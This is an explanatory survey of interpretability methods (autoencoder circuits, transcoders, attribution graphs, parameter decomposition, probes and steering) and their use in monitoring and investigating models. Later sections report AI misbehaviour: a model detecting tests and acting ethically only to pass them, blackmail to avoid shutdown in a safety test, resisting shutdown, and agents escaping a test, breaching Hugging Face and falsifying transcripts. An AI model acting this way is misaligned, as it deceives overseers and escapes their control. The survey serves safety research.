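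The problem resembles the older one of choosing how powerful a probe should be, and some of the same controls help. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks and found that its score stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose above chance when the layer was far larger than the input. A trained model's score therefore needs to be compared with that of an untrained copy of the same size. Both scores should come from the same kind of map, tested on inputs that were not in its training data.

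## Can features and circuits be combined in one account?

A circuit of attention heads shows where information travels but not what the information is. Researchers can use a dictionary of sparse autoencoder units to describe what activations contain, but the dictionary doesn't show how the model computes those contents. Since 2024, some have tried to explain both the contents and the computation by using the learned units as the nodes of a circuit. Others start from the weights, either by splitting an existing model's matrices into small parts or by training a model with very few weights to explain.

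### Autoencoder units as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They then wrote each activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a unit's direction, each f is that unit's activation, b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error. The equation is exact however bad the autoencoder is, because ε contains everything the units miss. The researchers could therefore treat units and errors as parts of the model and estimate the effect of patching each one. They used integrated gradients for this, kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, and then selected connections in a similar way.

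Marks and colleagues mainly tested subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas recovering half took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates the advantage of autoencoder units. First, the "neurons" were individual entries of the activation vectors, including the residual stream, and Arora and colleagues later found that MLP neurons give circuits about as sparse as autoencoder units do. Second, each error term counted as one node, although it is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information. Performance fell severely when Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream.

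For one type of sentence, they labelled a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some units detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause, and the model uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. This account is much more informative than a list of heads, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

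An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its accuracy was only 61.9%. A person then read the labels of the units in the classifier's circuit and picked out those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Removing them raised accuracy to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93.1%. This didn't require examples of male nurses or female professors, or advance knowledge that gender was the problem.

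### Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

The effect of an autoencoder unit before an MLP on a unit after it depends on the input. In the toy neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), raising a from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if b is 1 and has no effect if b is 0. A real MLP mixes thousands of such neurons. Patching can measure how much an earlier unit affects a later one on a given input, but the effect may be different on another input.

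Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by replacing the MLP. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input x. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where TC(x) is the prediction and zᵢ is the activation of unit i. As with a pair of MLP neurons, an earlier unit s contributes to the input of a later unit t at the same token position by

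z_s × (decoder of s · encoder of t)

The activation z_s depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights. The nonlinearity is now in the nodes rather than the connections, since each unit still applies its own ReLU to the total.

Researchers can use the fixed part to infer what a unit responds to without reading example texts. When Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one GPT-2 unit's encoder vector by the token embeddings, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the unit probably responds to Polish and similar surnames. Transcoder units were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder units. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder units and 38 of 50 autoencoder units.

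### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

In an ordinary transcoder, a unit writes only to the output of its own layer. Models often repeat or strengthen the same information over several layers, which produces long chains of nearly identical units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to shorten these chains. A unit still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

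predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ (W_dec from layer k to layer ℓ) a_k, for all k ≤ ℓ

where a_k holds the activations of the units that read at layer k. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long, against 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

Anthropic trained versions with up to 10 million units for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the 10-million-unit version replaced all the research model's MLPs, the top next-token prediction stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. To exclude easy tokens, the test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

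A replacement that changes the answer half the time is not good enough for studying individual answers, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add back the error at every layer and position.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run.
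4. Calculate the contribution of every active unit, input token and error term to every later unit and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.

The corrected replacement gives exactly the model's output on this prompt. Because the attention weights and normalisation factors are now constants, each unit's input is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Suppose a unit that promotes "Austin" receives 2 from a "Texas" unit, 3 from a "capital" unit and −0.5 from an error term. Its input is 4.5, and its activation is the same if that is above its threshold. An attribution graph diagrams these contributions. Pruning the graph typically removes about 90% of its nodes and 20% of the behaviour it explains.

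### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out that the state is Texas or has only memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

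The researchers read the texts that activate each unit in the graph and grouped similar units by hand. The "Dallas" group contributes to a "Texas" group. Separately, a "capital" group contributes to a "say a capital" group, whose units promote the names of capital cities in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both contribute to "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut, so the model seems to use both the shortcut and these steps.

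The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They inhibited each group of units by setting the units to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give a word that was not a capital.

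They then ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a "California" group in the same position as "Texas". When they inhibited "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". The swap resembles the Jacobian-lens experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant", but the graph also shows which units led to "Texas" and which used it.

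Some of the agreement between the graph and these tests is automatic. The intervention fixes MLP outputs over a range of layers, so its direct effects on units inside that range must match the graph, even if the graph is wrong about the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Using negative multiples is also a stronger intervention than removal and could push the model into unusual states. The swap is better evidence, because few explanations without an intermediate "Texas" step would predict "Sacramento".

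### Errors and altered mechanisms

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Error terms are a common obstacle because they contribute to later units but nothing in the graph accounts for them. For the research model, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens along paths that avoided error terms, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders. Errors can dominate on unusual text. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace how the model had come to refuse.

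The replacement model may also reach the right output in a different way from the original. In a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" units strengthening each other over many layers. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this to a single step, which makes the graph easier to read. But if the original model does strengthen the two in turn, the simpler graph misrepresents its computation.

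To measure such differences, the researchers made the same change to the activations in the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers, faster in magnitude than in direction. Within a graph, the calculated influence of one unit on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first unit. A graph is therefore useful for forming hypotheses about neighbouring steps, but unreliable for predicting the exact effect of a change many layers later.

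Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared circuit tracing with an existing explanation. Earlier researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 small that, in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", promote years after the given one and suppress years before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 units on the same model and built a graph for this sentence. Many of the influential units clearly related to larger numbers, and Goodfire found them without designing special patching experiments.

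The transcoder units' effects only loosely matched those of the neurons. One unit promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. The transcoder seems to have split a general comparison into many special cases. However, Goodfire chose the units from one prompt, and combining several prompts might have produced a cleaner result.

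Researchers can now repeat such tests fairly easily. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library for openly available models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

### Adding attention to the graph

Fixing the attention weights leaves out the most interesting part of some computations. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" token but does not explain why the model attended to that token. The older two-head account of induction does explain it, so the newer method was worse on this prompt.

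Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. If sparse autoencoders describe the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of units, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a unit at the query position, and bⱼ and uⱼ are those of a unit at the key position. Suppose two query units have activations 2 and 1, and one key unit has activation 3. If the matrix weights the two pairs by 0.5 and −1, they contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 1 × 3 × (−1) = −3 to the score, which cancel. A list of the pairs would show both effects, which can't be seen from the score alone. The list can be long, because 100 active units at each position make 10,000 pairs.

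In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward responded partly to any name and partly to a match between units for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed those units at "Sally", but only when calculating the attention scores, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on about 3–10% of the heads, but on fewer than half as many if they kept the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests self-repair by the other heads.

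The method also helped with multiple-choice questions. When asked when World War II ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The original graph had only traced the letter B back to the B in the question. The extended graph showed that certain heads attend to options where "correct answer" units are active. When the researchers suppressed those units on 1945 and activated them on another option, the model chose that option instead. They could not trace how the "correct answer" units arose, because error terms obscured the earlier steps.

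Sometimes the result is encoded in which attention heads attend to a word. For "The color of a banana is yellow?", one set of heads attends to "banana" if the colour is right, and another set does if it is wrong. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs these heads compared changed the answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

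Information can pass through many combinations of heads between two distant units, so the researchers placed autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer to keep each step short. But this loses the main advantage of transcoders, because the connections through MLPs are no longer linear. The method also explains only attention scores, not attention weights, which depend on the scores at all positions.

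### Connections beyond a single prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and a small change to the prompt can activate different units. When Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, the model answered that it didn't know. The graph showed "preschool" units activating units for "I don't know". A unit for hard problems also contributed. When the same prompt asked for the square root of 25 instead, the hard-problem unit was inactive and the model answered the question.

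Labels may not carry over between prompts either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no unit that was active on all of them. Each unit that seemed to mean "say 'during'" covered only some of the contexts, and the coverage narrowed as the transcoder grew.

An alternative is to read the fixed connections between units, which are the same for every prompt, but interference makes them hard to interpret. When features overlap, a unit's decoder vector has a nonzero dot product with the encoder vectors of many unrelated units, including some that are never active at the same time as it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats this interference as one of the main obstacles to reading a network like a program.

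Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by weighting each connection by how often its two units are active together. For a fixed connection V from unit i to unit j, their measure, called TWERA, is

TWERA = V × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

The fraction is the average activation of i, with more weight on texts where j is strongly active. If V is 0.5 and the fraction is 2, the result is 1. If the two units are never active together, the result is 0, however large V is. This removes many meaningless connections, but it also hides inhibition, because a unit that completely prevents another from activating will never be active alongside it. The measure also covers only direct connections and leaves out those that pass through attention.

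### Two units for "green"

A unit's connections to other units can help correct a label based on example texts. While studying how Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one unit represented sums ending in 5. It responds to the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and it activates units that represent sums ending in 5. The mistake was easy to make because similar texts activate both kinds of unit.

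In May 2026 Anthropic tested whether connections help in general. It asked a Claude model to name the colour of grass in one word. Two units in its cross-layer transcoder, A and B, seemed equally likely to be responsible for the answer, "Green". Both were active on the same token, responded to text about green in computer code, and promoted tokens related to green. But inhibiting unit B changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting unit A had no effect.

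The two units differed in which other units they fed into. Unit A's strongest connections by the TWERA measure led to units for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that stand for colours on web pages. Unit B's led to units for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green". This suggested that unit A should matter when the model is asked for a colour's hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green and inhibited unit A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

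They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking units. In each group, inhibiting one unit changed the model's answer to a given prompt and inhibiting the others did not. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the units in each group from most to least likely to have the effect, and the researchers scored the rank of the correct one as

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

Zero is perfect, and random ranking would average 0.5. If the correct unit comes second out of four, the score is 1/3.

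| Information about each unit | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Example texts | 0.457 |
| Example texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Example texts and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With example texts alone, the usual basis for labels, the grader did little better than chance. The groups were chosen to be hard to tell apart by their example texts, so the score doesn't measure how well example texts distinguish units that look different. Downstream connections helped noticeably more than promoted tokens, but the grader was still far from perfect when given all the information. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

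The researchers also tried the idea on a safety test in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Of several units related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. When the researchers increased the units' activations, only that one led the model to blackmail.

### Splitting the weights into parts

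Transcoders describe an MLP with a set of new functions, so someone who wants to know what the model's own weights do still has to relate those functions to the weights. Parameter decomposition instead looks for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of one matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), the second component outputs (0, 0), so removing it doesn't change the result.

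Apollo Research tried an early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on toy networks whose mechanisms were known. The method largely recovered those mechanisms, even in cases where a network computed more functions than it had neurons. But it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed separate mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that takes less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. It learns to predict which pieces are needed for each input, and tests the prediction by removing random amounts of the rest. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to a toy model of induction and part of GPT-2 small.

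*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method searches for the combination of unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, rather than removing pieces at random, and training then reduces that damage. The search matters because pieces can cancel each other. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same activation. Removing both has no effect, so both might look irrelevant, but removing only one changes the activation by 5. A decomposition passes the stricter test only if any combination of the unneeded pieces can be removed, fully or partly, without harm.

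Under standard training, the pieces reproduced the model's behaviour with a better balance between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders did on the same model. They were about as interpretable as transcoder units and less prone to splitting one concept into many. The method also works on attention layers without special treatment. Most of the pieces it found there spread over several heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit of analysis. In one layer, a piece of the query matrix that responds to certain forms of verbs such as "is" combines with a piece of the key matrix to detect phrases like "it is".

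Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces as nodes in attribution graphs, for example to trace how the model chooses between gendered pronouns and how it closes brackets. They also edited some of the weights by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions as intended. In a post accompanying *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they write that the approach is more or less ready for models that people care about. Their claim is still a forecast, because their evidence comes from a model about half the size of GPT-2 small.

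### Training models with few weights

Another option is to train the model with sparse weights from the start. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by a team at OpenAI, describes models trained on Python code with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero. After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels.

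The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

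The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. This account covers both representations and transformations down to individual weights, without error terms or a replacement model.

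Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket over 10. The researchers therefore correctly predicted that the model would fail to recognise nesting in long lists. Long lists also caused this failure in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a surprising failure on new inputs is a harder test of a description than reproducing behaviour on the original ones.

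The method's main drawback is that sparse models take far more computation to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ordinary ones. Keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult. As a possible way around these limits, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The early results are promising, but the sparse model is then a replacement for the original, so researchers would have to check that it computes things in the same way.

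### How a model decides to call a tool

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of analysis by using a different method for each step. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses activation patching, a steering vector and transcoders to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to use a tool, such as a program that runs code, or answer in words. Its 500 pairs of long prompts each differ in a single verb. The model begins a tool call when the verb is "write" and an ordinary answer when it is "discuss".

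Patching showed that the decision whether to call a tool is present at the last position of the prompt by layer 24. Replacing the activation there in a "discuss" prompt with the one from a "write" prompt produced a tool call every time. The researchers then averaged the difference between the two kinds of activation to get a vector. Adding it on "discuss" prompts made the model call a tool, and subtracting it on "write" prompts prevented the call. The vector had a weaker effect in long customer-service conversations with many tools, where adding it produced calls in 70.0% of cases and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls.

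The vector alone can't show whether "write" adds a signal to call a tool or "discuss" removes one, because the difference between the activations is the same either way. To find out which happens, Gong and colleagues used transcoders to examine the MLPs in layers 20 to 23, which supply most of the difference. The larger contribution came from units that are more active on verbs like "discuss" and whose output opposes the vector. The instructions and formatting around the request already make the model tend to call a tool, and "write" mostly leaves that tendency unchanged. Removing the output of five suppressing units, out of 655,360, led to tool calls on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts.

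They also traced how later layers use the result. Three attention heads attend more to the part of the prompt that shows the format of a tool call, and one transcoder unit in layer 34 promotes the marker that opens the call. Restoring that unit's "write" value produced calls on 37.0% of the "discuss" prompts, nearly as many as patching its entire MLP did (41.0%). The balance between suppressing and promoting units was similar in all seven models they tested. They have not worked out how a request's wording activates the suppressing units, and no small circuit they found closely reproduced the decision by itself.

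## Which kind of analysis do monitoring, steering and investigation need?

A company that wants to stop people from using its model for cyberattacks needs a signal that is high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. It doesn't need to know how the model produces the signal, or whether the model uses it, as long as the signal stays accurate on the requests people send. Steering is more demanding, because researchers have to find something that changes the output as they intend. Investigators who want to know why a model misbehaved need evidence about causes, though they may not need a circuit.

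### Probes as monitors

A second language model can monitor a model by reading every conversation, but this can double the cost. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the company's deployment of such probes in Gemini.

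Long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple linear probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens come with 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is about −1 and the probe misses the attack. Using the highest single score would catch it, but would also flag a harmless prompt if just one of its tokens scored 5.

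The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. The attack then scores 5, while a window with one stray token scores (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4. (The actual probe also learns how much weight to give each token.) These are some of the error rates:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
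|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Probe using ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

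The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. By this measure, the windowed probe did nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

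The researchers fixed the problem with long inputs without knowing how Gemini recognises a cyberattack. They only had to understand how the probe combined its scores. Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness. The windowed probe missed more than two in five attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes further limits. Its labels come from a language model acting as judge, and it is still unknown whether its probes work on other deployed systems. The experiments cover users who try to misuse a model, so it is an open question how well the probes would work on a model that tries to evade them, particularly if developers also use the probes' scores in training.

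That question matters most for deception. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) compared activations on prompts that call for a function such as honesty with activations on reference prompts that do not. They used the main direction of difference to detect lying and to make models more honest. The second use raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This result is better evidence that the method can control answers than that it can catch a model that lies strategically.

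*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) notes that later researchers used probes to catch "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave on a cue. The researchers therefore know the right answer in advance. Deception that arises by itself may look different inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) warns that a detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception.

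### Sparse autoencoders compared with plain probes

In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported that probes on sparse autoencoder units did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Autoencoders had seemed likely to improve monitors because, if a few units carry a concept, a probe that reads only those units has less opportunity to fit accidental patterns, and people can read the units' labels to see what the probe relies on. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites DeepMind's result as part of its case against the field.

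Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on 113 classification tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the autoencoder units whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a probe on those. They then asked whether adding this method would help a practitioner who already had five standard ones. The practitioner picks whichever method does best on validation data, and only that method's test score counts. This prevents the common error of trying many autoencoders and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

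When data was plentiful and balanced, the practitioner chose the autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoders also brought no average improvement when training examples were few or one class was rare, although they should have had an advantage in those conditions. Plain logistic regression also did better in a direct comparison on noisy labels, where validation data would mislead the practitioner. The autoencoder units helped to reveal flaws in the datasets, but simple baselines revealed similar ones.

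The autoencoder probes also often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, such as when they were in a different language. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues used a language model to rank eight units by how relevant their labels were to the task, then removed the least relevant. This improved AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks, but the third needed all eight units. Readable labels therefore helped somewhat in removing unhelpful units, but not enough to make the autoencoder probes the better choice.

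### When a known mechanism would help

Defenders of mechanistic work reply that a monitor based on correlation may fail on new inputs. Suppose all the lies in a probe's training data occur in role-play and all the honest statements occur outside it. Let d be 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 for role-play and 0 otherwise. A probe that computes d + r separates lies from honest statements perfectly on this data, since every lie scores 2 and every honest statement scores 0. But a lie outside role-play and an honest statement within it would both score 1, so the probe could not separate them.

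Tracing which later components use the probe's direction might reveal this problem, but so would collecting examples of honest role-play. The evidence so far favours collecting the data. Kramár and colleagues got their broadest improvements by combining better probe designs with more varied training examples. Google DeepMind's team had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable units would work better on new kinds of input, but Nanda and colleagues write that this was mostly false.

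Knowledge of mechanisms is more useful when nobody can collect the right examples, as with a model that has learned to evade its monitors. It can also help developers decide what to monitor. For example, Anthropic used connections inside Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the one desperation unit that could lead the model to blackmail. Monitoring the similar-looking units would mainly detect when the model was discussing desperation.

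### Steering and its baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the standard comparison of steering methods. It uses 500 concepts taken from the labels of public autoencoder units. For each concept, a method must detect text that contains it and make Gemma-2 write about it while following an unrelated instruction. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 separately for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so any low rating pulls it down. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets 0.

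| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder unit with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
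| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

How well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to whether it will change behaviour. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, as we would expect if the directions for reading and changing a feature differ. Labelled examples made it much easier to find an autoencoder unit that detected a concept, but the units chosen this way were no better for steering.

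The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using the model's internals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate labels partly explain the poor steering results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and relabelled units with a supervised procedure and found that autoencoders then steered almost as well as LoRA. This is better evidence for the directions than for the original method, because the procedure needs supervision. LoRA itself was also well behind prompting in AxBench.

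Prompting is a poor option when the prompt itself can distort the model's behaviour. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. More realistic tests would have been hard to write, so Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

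The best vector for reducing the model's awareness of being tested came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it. The researchers had only a very partial understanding of how the model recognised tests. Steering can have side effects, so a higher rate of misbehaviour does not by itself prove that the model would misbehave when it believed a situation was real. Researchers need further checks to separate the loss of test awareness from other damage.

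### Finding out why a model misbehaved

Attribution graphs are most useful in an investigation when several possible causes are active at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, in its preschool persona, declined to give the square root of 27, units for preschool and a unit for hard problems both contributed. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the hard-problem unit was also active when the persona was a graduate student, so it could not explain the refusal by itself. Tripling the activation of one preschool unit made the model answer "I'm 5 years old!" when asked its age, instead of saying as usual that it is an AI. Researchers used the graph to choose which units to test, and further experiments separated a main cause from a contributing one.

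Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight only about a quarter of the time. An agent's misbehaviour may also develop over thousands of steps, which makes a complete graph impractical. Investigators can often begin with simpler evidence. For example, Nanda and colleagues describe looking for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from resisting shutdown, which tests an explanation of the cause without identifying any of the model's components.

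Autoencoders have done better in investigations than in monitoring, because investigators may not know what to look for. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and autoencoders helped other researchers who did not know the goal to discover it. Nanda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are a powerful tool for finding things researchers did not expect, but that a researcher who already has a clear question should build a dataset for it.

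*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Agents with this tool also outperformed the baselines on a benchmark that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model.

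However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description could help the second model rebuild the activation and still contain false statements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that the method may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, which seems essential for any use of this kind.

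Investigators do not always have access to a model's internals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a personal blog post, reviews the published reports. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR could not query the main model, and its 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

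Activations could have given the investigators a record that the agents had not edited. A simpler tool might have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI says its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day earlier, but the monitor was not running.

### The arguments against starting from circuits

Zou and colleagues argue that representations are worth studying at their own level, and that circuits are unlikely to explain neural networks fully even in principle. Their evidence comes from networks in which each layer adds to a running sum, as in transformers. Some image-recognition networks of this type keep working when researchers remove entire layers, and language models are similarly robust. Zou and colleagues infer that such networks refine their representations gradually, and call the findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

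This conclusion is too strong. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer. Removing one reduces the total from 6 to 4, and the answer stays the same. A circuit with three nodes, each connected to the output, explains both results. The indirect object circuit includes backup heads to account for similar robustness. Robustness to removal is evidence against explanations in which every component is indispensable, but circuits can include redundancy.

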